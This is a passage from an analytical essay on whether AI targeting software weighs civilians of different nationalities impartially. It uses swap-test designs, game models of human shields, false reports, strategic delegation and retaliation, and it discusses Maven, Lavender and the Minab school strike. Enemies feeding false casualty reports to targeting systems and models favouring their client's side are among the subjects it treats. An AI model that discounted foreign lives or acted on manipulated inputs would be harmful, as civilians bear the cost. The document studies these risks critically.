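| Jensen and colleagues | State receiving the advice | Nuclear threats and use |
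| Payne | Neither side's nationality | Escalation and nuclear use |

Mazeika, Trhlik and their colleagues ran true swap tests, but their models were not acting for either side. Drinkall ran a partial swap test by moving the war to another region. This changes who the victims are likely to be, but it also changes the attackers, so it cannot show whether a model favours its own side. Jensen and colleagues swapped only the client. Payne measured only aggression, which is a poor substitute for measuring partiality. A model that rarely recommends strikes may still ignore enemy civilians when it does, and a highly aggressive model may show equally little concern for people on every side.

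A better test would assign the model a side and vary whose civilians are in danger. In the example of the army that has to capture a town, suppose one soldier and *c* civilians would die under plan A, and three soldiers and one civilian would die under plan B. A rule that counts a soldier *k* times as much as a civilian switches from plan A to plan B when *c* rises above 2*k* + 1. The tester raises *c* until the recommendation changes. If it changes at six when the residents are foreigners, *k* is 2.5. If it changes at three when they are the army's own citizens, *k* is 1. The model would then be counting one fellow citizen as much as 2.5 foreigners, which fails the test that Margalit and Walzer proposed for soldiers.

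The tester should next have the model advise the other army. If it then favours that army's citizens, it is partial to whichever side it serves. If it still favours the first country's citizens, the bias concerns nationality, and the second army would be relying on a model that favours the enemy's citizens over the army's own. Because identical runs often give different answers, the tester would have to ask each question many times and look for the value of *c* at which the model recommends each plan half the time.

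## What can an enemy do against an impartial system?

An enemy who knows that an army's software weighs everyone's life equally can predict much of what it will recommend. The standard illustration of this danger is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose two armies are deciding whether to keep a local truce. If both keep it, each scores 3, and if both break it, each scores 1. If only one breaks it, that army scores 5 and the other scores 0.

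A selfish player always breaks the truce, because it scores 5 instead of 3 if the opponent keeps the truce and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent breaks it. An impartial player, which maximises the sum of the two scores, always keeps the truce, because the total is then 6 instead of 5 if the opponent keeps it and 5 instead of 2 if the opponent breaks it. When the two meet, the selfish player scores 5 and the impartial player scores 0.

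The impartial player has still done as well as it could by its own standard, since a total of 5 beats the 2 from mutual defection. The game is therefore not evidence that impartiality makes people worse off overall, but it does show that one army may bear the whole loss, which a government would find hard to defend to its soldiers. The game also holds the opponent's choice fixed. If the armies were going to meet again, an opponent who expected retaliation might have kept the truce, for a total of 6.

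Moderate favouritism doesn't solve the problem. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) sets out a formula that psychologists use for concern about others,

*u* = α*r*(self) + β*r*(other),

where *r* is each player's score. Equal weights give the player that maximises the sum. Now set α at 1 and lower β. Against an opponent who defects, cooperating is worth 5β and defecting is worth 1 + β, so the player cooperates if β is above a quarter. An army could therefore count its own side almost four times as much as the enemy and still keep a truce that the enemy was breaking. Against an opponent who cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3β and defecting is worth 5, so the player cooperates only if β is above two thirds. With β at 0.5, it would give in to a defector and betray a cooperator, which is a terrible way to encourage good conduct.

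*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a better player, which stops cooperating when it has evidence that the other side is uncooperative. No fixed weight on the opponent's score can make a player respond to the opponent's actions in this way.

### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain equals the other's loss. If the winner scores 10 and the loser −10, the sum is zero whoever wins. A system that weighted both sides equally would rate victory and defeat the same, so no army would want its advice.

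War isn't zero-sum, because both sides can lose lives that neither had to lose. Suppose two armies are fighting over a hill that is equally useful to each. One army's gain from holding it equals the other's loss, but a plan that kills 30 people is still worse than one that kills 10. An impartial system could rank those plans, though it would rank giving up the hill above both. It would recommend fighting only if who held the hill affected people's welfare, for example because one army would expel the villagers below.

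### A model of human shields

A human shield is a person whom one side places near a military target so that the enemy will hesitate to attack it. Suppose a rocket launcher will kill ten people unless an attacker destroys it. The attacker gives each shield's death a weight *w* relative to each life the strike would save, and strikes if

*V* > *w* × *n*,

where *V* is the value of the target, here 10, and *n* is the number of shields. The defender pays 1 for each shield, perhaps in lost support, and loses 12 if the attacker destroys the launcher.

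| Life weight | Shields needed to deter | Cost of the shields | Defender's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | No shields |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Ten shields |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | Five shields |

With a weight of 0.5, the defender would have to give up 20 to save a launcher worth 12, so he leaves it unprotected. The attacker destroys it, and neither the nearby civilians nor the ten people it threatened die. With a weight of 1 or 2, the shields deter the attack and the launcher kills the ten people.

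Once the shields are in place, the impartial attacker, with a weight of 1, makes no mistake, since ten lives are at stake either way. But the enemy placed the shields because of that weight. If the weight had been below 10/12, or about 0.83, shielding would not have been worthwhile. Unlike in the single round of the prisoner's dilemma, impartiality fails here by its own standard, because the enemy reacts to the rule and more people die.

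The model also suggests that shielding won't work for some targets. A target worth 100 to an attacker with a weight of 1 would need 100 shields, and the burden of using them would far exceed the 12 that the target is worth to the defender. *The Paradox of Using Human Shields in War* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2014) makes a similar point about real fighting. Guerrillas can protect a minor target, such as an arms depot, if they bring enough civilians, but shields will not save a missile launcher that is ready to fire. It cites video clips from Gaza in 2008–09 in which Israel held back from attacking shielded buildings and fighters. The Israeli army released those clips to show its restraint, so they can't be used to tell how often it attacked anyway.

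Whether an enemy uses human shields depends largely on how much he would lose by doing so. A commander who cares about the civilians would lose a great deal, whereas one already fighting in a crowded city might lose almost nothing. *Human shields in modern armed conflicts* (Rubinstein and Roznai 2011) reports that Hamas said it had no option but to fight in densely populated areas because Israel had sealed off Gaza. If civilians are present because they live there, changing the weight the attacker gives to their lives may do little to move them or the fighters.

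Insurgents can also choose how closely to mix with a population. Kaplan, Kress and Szechtman (2009), in *Confronting Entrenched Insurgents*, model a government deciding whether to attack a stronghold from which insurgents kill its citizens. Suppose 100 insurgents will kill 80 citizens unless 125 soldiers attack. If the soldiers know exactly where the insurgents are and both sides shoot equally well, the attack costs

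125 − √(125² − 100²) = 50 soldiers.

The government adds a penalty for the deaths of civilians around the insurgents, in proportion to the number of insurgents it kills. If the penalty is 0.2 for each insurgent, the total loss is 70, which is less than the 80 citizens the insurgents would otherwise kill, so the government attacks. If the insurgents mix more closely with the villagers and raise the penalty to 0.5, the total loss is 100, and the government does not attack. The insurgents then kill 80 citizens whom the government would have saved if it had ignored the villagers' deaths. If the penalty alone exceeds the number of citizens at risk, Kaplan and colleagues call the stronghold "out of bounds", because no number of soldiers would make an attack worthwhile.

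### When the enemy guesses wrong

In the first model, no civilians die as shields as long as the defender knows the attacker's weight. Now suppose the weight is 1 but the defender believes it is 2. He posts five shields and thinks the launcher is safe. The attacker compares ten lives with five and strikes, killing all five.

The defender can make this mistake even if he is unsure of the weight. Suppose he thinks it is either 2 or 0.5. By using five shields, he gives up 5 in value for a chance to save a target worth 12. The gamble is worthwhile to him if he puts the probability of the higher weight above 5/12, or about 42 per cent. If the two weights are equally likely, he will take the gamble, and five civilians will die half the time.

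Humphreys (2026), in *Human shields*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different model. Rebels choose what share *r* of their fighters to hide among civilians, the state chooses how much force *s* to use in populated areas (both from 0 to 1), and civilians judge the state by what it does. The state wants to kill fighters, but it loses θ for each unit of force it uses, and θ is higher if it cares more about civilians. Let *a* be the share of the hidden fighters that a full-force attack would kill. The state's net gain per unit of force is then *ar* − θ, so the state attacks only if *r* is above θ/*a*.

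If everyone knows θ, the rebels hide fighters up to exactly that point. With *a* at 0.8 and θ at 0.4, they hide half their fighters and the state holds its fire. If θ doubled, they would hide all their fighters. The rebels benefit from the state's concern, but no civilians die.

In Humphreys's model, more hiding provokes an attack because the civilians are already there and every extra fighter makes the area a more valuable target. More shields prevented an attack in the launcher example because the defender added civilians while the target stayed the same. In both cases, a more careful attacker gives the enemy a stronger reason to use civilians for protection.

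Civilians begin to die when neither they nor the rebels know θ. States that care least about civilians gain most from force, and attacking reveals how little they care. More moderate states all hold back, so nobody can tell them apart. Rebels who hide enough fighters to exploit a moderate state may find they face a ruthless one. Humphreys describes parts of the analysis as work in progress, and notes that some violence occurs even with full information if each extra unit of force costs the state more than the last. Still, secrecy leads to civilian deaths in both models.

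### Provocation below the threshold

Cohen and Bitton (2015), in *The Threshold Requirement in Asymmetric Conflicts*, ask how much terrorism a strong state will tolerate before it goes to war with a weak state that sponsors it. In each period of their model, the weak state chooses how much damage to inflict, and the strong state either endures it or starts a full-scale war. The weak state always prefers to avoid war. The model does not include shields.

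If the two states meet only once and war would do the strong state 300 units of damage, the weak state inflicts 300 units through its attacks. The strong state can't credibly threaten to fight over less, because war would harm it more than enduring the attacks.

Repeated encounters make smaller threats credible. Suppose the damage is 20 in each period and all the periods together count for ten times as much as one. The strong state won't start an unprovoked war, because it would lose 300 to prevent 200 in damage. But if it ignores a provocation, the damage will rise to 30 in each later period. The total would then be 300 plus the damage from the provocation itself, so war becomes worthwhile and the weak state has a reason not to provoke the strong one.

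The two states could also cancel the war and agree to return to damage of 20. That would cost the strong state about 200, which is less than the war would cost. The weak state can foresee this offer, so it provokes the strong state anyway. A line at 100 remains credible despite such bargaining. If war would reduce the damage to 70 a period, it would cost 300 + 700 = 1,000. Returning to the old level would also cost 1,000, plus the damage from the latest provocation, so the strong state fights. Cohen and Bitton think this helps to explain why international law permits full-scale war only in response to a substantial attack.

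In this model, the weak state exploits the strong state even though the strong state is completely selfish. Impartiality could make the exploitation worse. If the weak state would lose 3,000 in a war, a strong state that counted those losses in the single encounter would endure damage of up to 3,300 before fighting. Counting any benefit the weak state gets from the attacks would raise this figure.

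Real leaders may not know where the threshold is. Cohen and Bitton cite Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah, who said after the 2006 Lebanon war that he would not have ordered the provocation that started it had he anticipated Israel's response. A model in which both sides know the costs can explain a stable threshold, but not that kind of error.

### Discounting shields

One possible response is to give harm to human shields less weight. In the newspaper article *Human shields*, Rubinstein and Roznai accept that a democracy must often limit how it fights, but complain that the current rules let the use of shields restrict it too much. According to *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law and in Domestic Criminal Law* (Dorf, 2014), they would exclude voluntary shields from the count of expected civilian harm and presume that anyone whose status is unclear is an involuntary shield. They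 would still protect involuntary shields, but if proportionality normally permitted civilian harm up to *X*, they would permit up to *X* + *Y* when the enemy used such shields.

A small *Y* can make things worse. In the launcher example, an impartial attacker holds back only if he sees at least 10 shields. If a new rule raised that number to 11, the defender would post 11, since that is still fewer than the 12 he would lose with the launcher. If the rule raised it to 13, he would give up shielding. The proposal therefore works only if *Y* is large enough, and the right size depends on losses that the attacker cannot observe. A defender who hadn't heard about the change might also post 10 shields as before, and the attacker would kill them all.

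Artz (2012), in *A Chink in the Armor*, argues that human shields should never stop an attack on a military target. She compares those who use shields to gamblers at a slot machine, who keep playing because they sometimes win. She reasons that if no attacker ever gave way, shielding would become useless and fewer civilians would die in the long run.

Dorf doubts that this would work. Even if the law allowed attackers to kill any number of shields, many countries would hold back for moral reasons or to protect their reputations, so shielding would still sometimes succeed. The launcher example supports him when the defender loses little by using shields. If using five of them is a total loss of only 0.5 to the defender, they are worth posting for a 5 per cent chance of saving the launcher. Civilian deaths can also weaken international and domestic support for the attacker, as Rubinstein's article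 argues. If the defender gains from these deaths, killing shields rewards the tactic that Artz wants to eliminate.

The moral objection is that a person forced to act as a shield has done nothing to deserve less protection. Dorf imagines a gunman who hides behind an innocent person while threatening to kill somebody else. As he reads New York's criminal law, the threatened man may not shoot through the innocent person to save himself, even if the same shot would save a hundred others. The law of war is already more permissive, so Dorf thinks anyone who wants to relax it further needs another argument. Deterrence might be one, since a military sets a policy for thousands of future cases, unlike a private citizen facing one gunman. But that argument works only if the policy makes shielding rarer.

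A discount can pass the swap test if it applies to shields of every nationality. An army would fail the test if it would storm a building full of foreign hostages but negotiate if the hostages were its own citizens. Margalit and Walzer used cases like this against Kasher and Yadlin.

A larger practical danger is that the attacker decides who counts as a shield. Van Schaack (2016), in *Human Shields*, argues that attackers too readily deny that shields are civilians, and that the proposed discounts have no basis in treaty law and would do little to deter ruthless opponents. Her example is Sri Lanka's civil war, where the government's defenders cited the Tamil Tigers' abuse of Tamil civilians to excuse the government's own unlawful attacks on those civilians. Kwai Pun (2026), in *Collateral Legitimacy*, argues that claims about shields and algorithmic targeting are often used to justify predictable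 civilian deaths after the event. If a program lowered a person's weight whenever an officer entered "human shield", officers who wanted approval for a strike would have a reason to enter it.

A system may have options besides striking a shielded target or leaving it alone. *Addressing the Use of Human Shields*, from GCSP, a security policy institute in Geneva, includes operational and tactical ways to get around shields among its solutions. A system that looked for another time or method of attack would reduce what an enemy gains from using shields, without giving anyone's life less weight.

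### False reports

An enemy may be able to deter a strike without real human shields by making the software count people who aren't there. Suppose a headquarters with a life weight of 1 receives a report that 15 civilians are next to the launcher. If the report is certainly true, the army holds back. But if half of all such reports are false, the expected number of deaths is 7.5 and the army strikes. When the report is true, that strike kills 15 people, so an enemy that lies about empty buildings also endangers people in occupied ones.

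Deception can also cause a system to leave civilians out of its count. When fighters dress as civilians, a recognition program is more likely to mistake real civilians for fighters, and an informant with a grudge may report a neighbour's house as a command post. As with the ethical governor, impartial weights do not protect people who have been wrongly labelled.

The problem affects any formula that relies on reports from interested parties. If a hospital ranks patients from two armies by severity and relies on each army's medics to rate the injuries, both sides have a reason to exaggerate. The hospital can solve this by examining the patients itself. Targeting staff can rarely examine a building, but they can record where each count came from and how often that source has been right. They should also not treat an unconfirmed count as zero.

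### Giving the software different aims

A government might do better by giving its software aims that differ from its own. Economists call this strategic delegation. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed in 1987 that the owner of a firm may earn more profit by telling the manager to pursue something other than profit. In a simple version, two identical firms choose how much to produce, and each earns 16 if both managers maximise profit. If one owner also rewards the manager for sales, that manager produces more and the rival cuts back. With the best such reward, the first firm earns 18 and its rival earns 9. If both owners reward sales, each firm earns only about 11.5.

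Even an impartial government could have a reason to delegate in this way. Suppose a neighbour is considering seizing a border district that is worth 10 to the state that holds it and 8 to the neighbour. Fighting would cost the defending state 4 and the neighbour 6, and each would have an even chance of ending up with the district. If the software cares only about the defending state, it compares

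½ × 10 − 4 = 1

with the zero it would get by giving way, and recommends fighting. The neighbour expects ½ × 8 − 6 = −2 from a war, so it stays at home. The total for both states is 10.

Impartial software would recommend giving way, because the total would be 8 if the government gave way and −1 if it fought. The neighbour would foresee this and seize the district, reducing the total from 10 to 8. The government would therefore come closer to its own impartial aim by installing software that ignored the neighbour's welfare.

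This argument has force, but only if the neighbour knows what the software will recommend and believes that nobody will overrule it. A decision-support system is a weak commitment because a human still decides. Cohen and Bitton suggest a human equivalent, in which a state elects hardline leaders so that its enemy does not expect to bargain its way out of a war. An autonomous weapon might be a stronger commitment, but only because it removes the person who could stop a mistaken or unlawful attack.

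If both states delegate to software that is more aggressive than their governments, they may end up in a war that neither wanted, much as the two firms both lose profit. Delegation also doesn't always favour aggression. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete by setting prices, owners gain by making their managers less aggressive. An army that used the theory to justify more aggressive software would first have to show which kind of contest it was in.

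### Retaliation and reciprocity

In repeated games, an army can protect itself by making its cooperation conditional. Suppose it keeps the truce until the enemy breaks it, then never keeps it again. After each round, the armies meet again with probability *d*. A selfish enemy expects 3/(1 − *d*) from keeping the truce and 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*) from breaking it. Keeping it is at least as good if *d* is one half or more.

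Conditional cooperation can also give the two sides a higher combined payoff. If *d* is 0.9, the armies meet ten times on average, and a lasting truce gives them a combined total of 60. If one army kept the truce unconditionally, a selfish enemy would break it every time, and the combined total would be 50.

But software that recalculated how to maximise the sum in each round could not make the threat of retaliation credible. Once the enemy has broken the truce, retaliation gives a total of 2 a round and continued cooperation gives 5, so the software would keep cooperating every time. The strong state in Cohen and Bitton's model had the same problem when bargaining made its threatened war unattractive. To deter an enemy, the system would have to follow a policy even when a new calculation favoured abandoning it.

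Retaliation can also prolong a conflict that began by accident. Under tit for tat, a player begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. If two players using this strategy are keeping a truce and an accident makes one of them appear to break it, they will take turns punishing each other. Their combined payoff will be 5 per round instead of 6 until one of them lets a breach pass. Armies make many accidental attacks, so a policy of always retaliating would be dangerous.

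The law of war also forbids an army from attacking civilians in retaliation for attacks on its own, and Artz notes that one side's use of shields does not release the other from its duties. The reason is that retaliation in the game falls on the player who defected, whereas the residents of a shelled town may have had no influence over the commander who broke the truce. An army therefore has to make other things conditional on the enemy's conduct, such as a ceasefire, a prisoner exchange or an offer to withdraw.

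Some enemies have little to gain from such exchanges. Artz argues that states usually want a reputation for keeping agreements, whereas many armed groups answer to neither voters nor treaty partners. She expects a group that hopes to replace the government to behave more like a state. An army may therefore find reciprocity easier with such a group than with other armed groups.

### Public rules and secret weights

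Brandt's approach to the laws of war suggests how an impartial system could follow a policy without recalculating it in every case. The system's designers would choose the rule that did the most good for everyone, taking into account how enemies would respond, and the software would apply that rule. Hare's distinction between two levels of moral thought also allows this.

For the launcher, such designers might give shields a weight of 0.8. The defender would then need 13 shields to deter an attack, more than the launcher is worth to him, so he would post none. The attacker would destroy the launcher, and nobody nearby would die. If the defender misjudged the rule and posted shields anyway, the attacker would kill at most 12 people to save ten. With a weight of 0.5, the attacker might kill as many as 19, and under Artz's rule there would be no limit. A small discount therefore does much less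 damage if the defender posts shields anyway, provided it is large enough to change the choice of a defender who understands the rule.

The best impartial case for counting shields at less than full weight rests on a prediction about how the enemy will respond, which the designers might get badly wrong. It gives no reason to discount people who merely live near a target, since nobody put them there in response to the rule. Because staff often can't tell these residents from shields, a government might reasonably give both groups full weight and accept that the enemy will sometimes exploit this.

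A government could instead keep its weights secret so that an enemy would not know how many shields to post, but the enemy can estimate the weights from which targets the army strikes and spares. Suppose it sees the army strike one launcher with eight civilians nearby and spare an identical one with 11. If the army used the same rule both times, its weight must be at least 0.91 and below 1.25. A few more cases would narrow the range.

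Until then, civilians bear the risk of the enemy's mistakes, as the shield models show. Secrecy also prevents courts and the public from checking whether the weights favour the army's own side, and a rule cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. As a compromise, the army could publish its general policy, including equal weights for civilians of every nationality, while withholding details of particular targets. An enemy would still learn something useful, but outsiders are more likely to trust a promise they can check.

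### What enemies have done

The field evidence doesn't settle whether restraint makes enemies more or less dangerous. *The Danger of a Perfect Strike* (Neugroschel, 2019), a thesis by a US Navy lawyer, argues that strict casualty limits encourage insurgents to fight from among civilians and treat them brutally. A published limit of zero would be especially easy to exploit, because one civilian could protect any target.

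Neugroschel opens with the Libyan city of Sirte, which the Islamic State controlled until local forces retook it in 2016 with the support of more than 495 American air strikes. She says the operation was expected to take weeks but lasted months because urban fighting was difficult and the group used human shields pervasively. About 700 pro-government fighters and 2,000 members of the Islamic State died. Outside groups estimated that the American strikes killed between 11 and 75 civilians, while the US military confirmed none. The case shows that fighting an enemy who uses shields can be slow and deadly for allied soldiers, but not that American restraint caused the shielding. The Islamic State was already killing civilians in Sirte before the air campaign began.

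Kaplan and colleagues cite an earlier study of Hamas and other Palestinian groups between 2001 and 2003. These groups retaliated with suicide bombings after Israel killed their operatives, but not after failed attempts that killed Palestinian civilians. If that pattern is right, sparing civilians would not have reduced such bombings. However, the finding covers only one tactic over three years and does not show whether the groups changed where they hid.

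Studies of other wars have found different effects. In Iraq, Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro (2012) found that insurgent attacks rose after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed them, perhaps because residents gave less help to whichever side had done the killing. In Chechnya, Jason Lyall (2009) compared villages that Russian artillery had shelled with similar villages it had not, and found that insurgent attacks fell by 24 per cent more in the shelled villages. The Iraq result suggests that an army can gain from restraint even if insurgent leaders show none in return, because civilians may give it more help. The Chechnya result suggests that restraint does not always bring this gain.

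Both studies counted attacks, but the shield models predict where fighters will position themselves. To test those predictions, researchers would need to compare similar places before and after an army changed its casualty limit, and find out whether the enemy knew about the change.

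## What has happened where these systems were used?

Armed forces seldom disclose which strikes relied on targeting software, so most of the public evidence comes from journalists, casualty monitors and unnamed officials. The armies concerned dispute some of it. Nobody can observe what the same officers would have done without the software.

### Somalia and the first years of Maven

Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for using AI in targeting. It began with computer vision software that picks out vehicles, people and other objects in images and video. Google worked on it first but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts the feeds from drones, satellites and other sources on one screen. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty monitor Airwars, uses Katrina Manson's reporting to date Maven's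 arrival in Somalia to December 2017. By then the United States had been carrying out raids and drone strikes there for over a decade, mostly against the armed group al-Shabaab.

Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
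| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, while the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier average of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise to 0.52 deaths per strike accounts for about 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about nine in 64 to perhaps 32 in 153. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in four.

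The software may have led to the extra strikes, since Maven's purposes included finding more targets and attacking them faster. A tool that cut deaths per strike by a quarter but doubled the number of strikes would raise total deaths by half.

Maven is hard to blame mainly because American policy changed at almost the same time. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules, let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have made strikes more frequent and more dangerous. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 air operations that linked civilian casualties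 to such rules. The policy change also came before December 2017, so the "before" period includes some strikes under the looser rules.

The counts are less reliable because it is often hard to tell who carried out a strike in Somalia. Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, published a warning that Airwars' broad criteria help it detect covert American strikes but can also lead it to attribute other forces' attacks to the United States.

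In The Intercept's version of *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) concluded that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair objection to claims of a proven benefit, but the policy changes could have hidden a benefit as easily as they could have created a false appearance of harm. The article contains no reply from the Pentagon. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. To test this, researchers would need to compare strikes planned with Maven against similar strikes planned without it under the same rules, but the Pentagon keeps the necessary information secret.

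In 2019, American special forces raided the compound in Syria of the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. During the raid, an early version of Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a farm labourer in the vehicle, said he and two friends were driving home from work. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

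Maven may have correctly identified the object as a vehicle. The three men had been safe because nobody had noticed them, but once Maven found them, their lives depended on a hurried judgement about who they were. Better detection will put more people in that position unless armies also get better at telling fighters from labourers.

Software's role in a strike can remain unclear even when an official says it helped to find the target. In February 2024 American air strikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. According to Airwars, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that Maven had helped to identify the targets, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026) reports that Central Command later said it "did not know" about AI's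 part in the strikes. A court can't reconstruct what the software contributed to a strike if the command that ordered the strike can't do so.

### Casualty limits in Gaza

The best-known allegations about targeting software concern Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. *'Lavender'* (2024), an article by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said a program called Lavender scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers had checked a sample and found the program right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly.

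Two of the officers also said the army's limits on civilian deaths varied with the target's rank. They said that early in the war the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior fighter, and that on several occasions it accepted more than 100 to kill a senior commander.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that analysts use to cross-reference intelligence. It said analysts must examine each target independently and commanders assess proportionality for each strike. In December 2024, Kingsley, Odenheimer and colleagues reported in The New York Times' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* that an order issued on the day of the Hamas attack had let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules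 had changed, but said its forces had followed the law. Two separate investigations therefore support the claim that there were numerical limits, but Lavender's role in choosing targets remains disputed.

Such a limit roughly implies how much weight a military gives to civilian lives. If a commander would accept 15 expected civilian deaths to kill a junior fighter but would refuse 16 because the harm is too great, he gives each civilian life about a fifteenth of the weight he gives to killing the fighter. But an officer with the same limit may assess each strike separately and refuse one with ten expected deaths, so the limit alone shows only that he gives each civilian life more than a sixteenth of that weight. If the military's account of its case-by-case assessments is right, it typically gave civilian lives more weight than the limits suggest.

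Raising the limit on civilian deaths with the target's rank can be impartial. If every civilian death counts equally, a limit of 15 for a junior fighter and 100 for a commander implies that killing the commander is worth nearly seven times as much. An impartial planner could agree if it would save that many more people. But rank is a poor guide to how many lives a strike would save. A commander who has lost contact with his men may threaten fewer people than a junior fighter beside a loaded rocket launcher.

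A limit of 15 civilian deaths gives an army no reason to wait and strike a man's car, killing one passer-by, instead of bombing his home at night and killing 14 relatives and neighbours. An impartial sum does give a reason to wait, because it counts the 13 additional deaths. Abraham's sources said the army often bombed suspects at home because they were easier to find there. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for civilian protection, describes a similar problem in American operations, where a target is easier to locate inside a house at night, but his children are likely to be there too.

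A limit on expected civilian deaths per strike also does not restrict the total. A thousand strikes with 15 expected deaths each would all pass, although together they would be expected to kill 15,000 civilians. A planner who added up the expected deaths would at least have to ask whether killing a thousand junior fighters justified that many civilian deaths, and whether the hundredth strike still achieved as much as the first.

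A fixed limit also ignores doubt about who the target is. Suppose killing a junior fighter really is worth 15 civilian lives, and the identification is correct with probability *p*. The expected gain is then only 15*p*, and the target himself adds 1 − *p* to the expected civilian deaths. A strike is worthwhile only if the expected number of other civilian deaths is below

15*p* − (1 − *p*),

which is 13.4 when *p* is 0.9 and 7 when *p* is 0.5. An army that relied on a score from software would have to lower the limit as the score fell.

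Margalit and Walzer would also ask whether the army would accept 15 deaths in the same house if the people inside were its own citizens. To answer that, an investigator would need to know both the limits reported for strikes on Palestinian homes and the limit that applied when officers believed Israeli hostages were in the building.

### The school at Minab

In the first 24 hours of American and Israeli attacks on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. By then Maven had grown from a detector of objects in video into a system for planning and coordinating whole operations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), it combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven contained Anthropic's language model Claude and had suggested and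 prioritised targets for the campaign.

One of those targets was an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Two Tomahawk missiles destroyed it. The Los Angeles Times puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب* (in Persian) quotes a count of at least 156 that the Republican congressman Thomas Massie gave in November when he tried to impeach Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. His count comprised 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents collecting their children, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a teacher's unborn child. Other reports put the toll above 170. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted a journalist who doubted the early Iranian figures because no independent source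 had confirmed them.

The Pentagon has not published a finding on the Minab school strike. In March, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that its investigators already thought American forces were probably responsible. Hegseth then announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, relayed CNN reporting that two phases of a separate damage assessment had confirmed American responsibility but that nobody had authorised the third (*Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers were holding the investigation's report until after the elections of 3 November, although staff had nearly finished it months earlier (relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the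 Midterms*, 2026). The Pentagon had still given no cause by 22 November, according to a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic (72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии*, 2026).

The clearest official finding since March therefore comes from the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, which in September found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The mission said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission's conclusion concerns the duty of precaution and does not depend on whether a person or a program proposed the target.

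Many people have blamed AI for the strike. Mehr's article describes it as a crime committed with artificial intelligence and blames "blind trust" in the technology, along with human failings. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation gave the Los Angeles Times a more detailed account, though they spoke anonymously and could not share everything. Years earlier, analysts had correctly recorded the site as part of a military compound. Satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. At least one analyst noticed and logged changes as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Before the war, staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

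On this account, the original error was in records that people kept, so it is misleading to say that AI chose the school if that means a program mistook a playground for a barracks. But the officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements may be accurate, because staff can rely on a tool for a check that its maker never promised, so nobody performs the check. It remains unclear what, if anything, Claude contributed to this target.

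A perfectly impartial formula would not have saved the children, because the data it was given would not have shown any children at the school. The journalist whom Fox News quoted also suggested that Iran was using civilians as shields, since the pupils included the children of naval officers. Even if that were true, it would not explain why American records listed the school itself as a military building.

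### Whether reviewers catch the errors

People reviewed the target at Minab, and by every account people approved the strikes in Gaza. Those who argue for keeping a human in charge assume that this person will notice when the software is wrong. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough, and they have found it in tasks much simpler than war.

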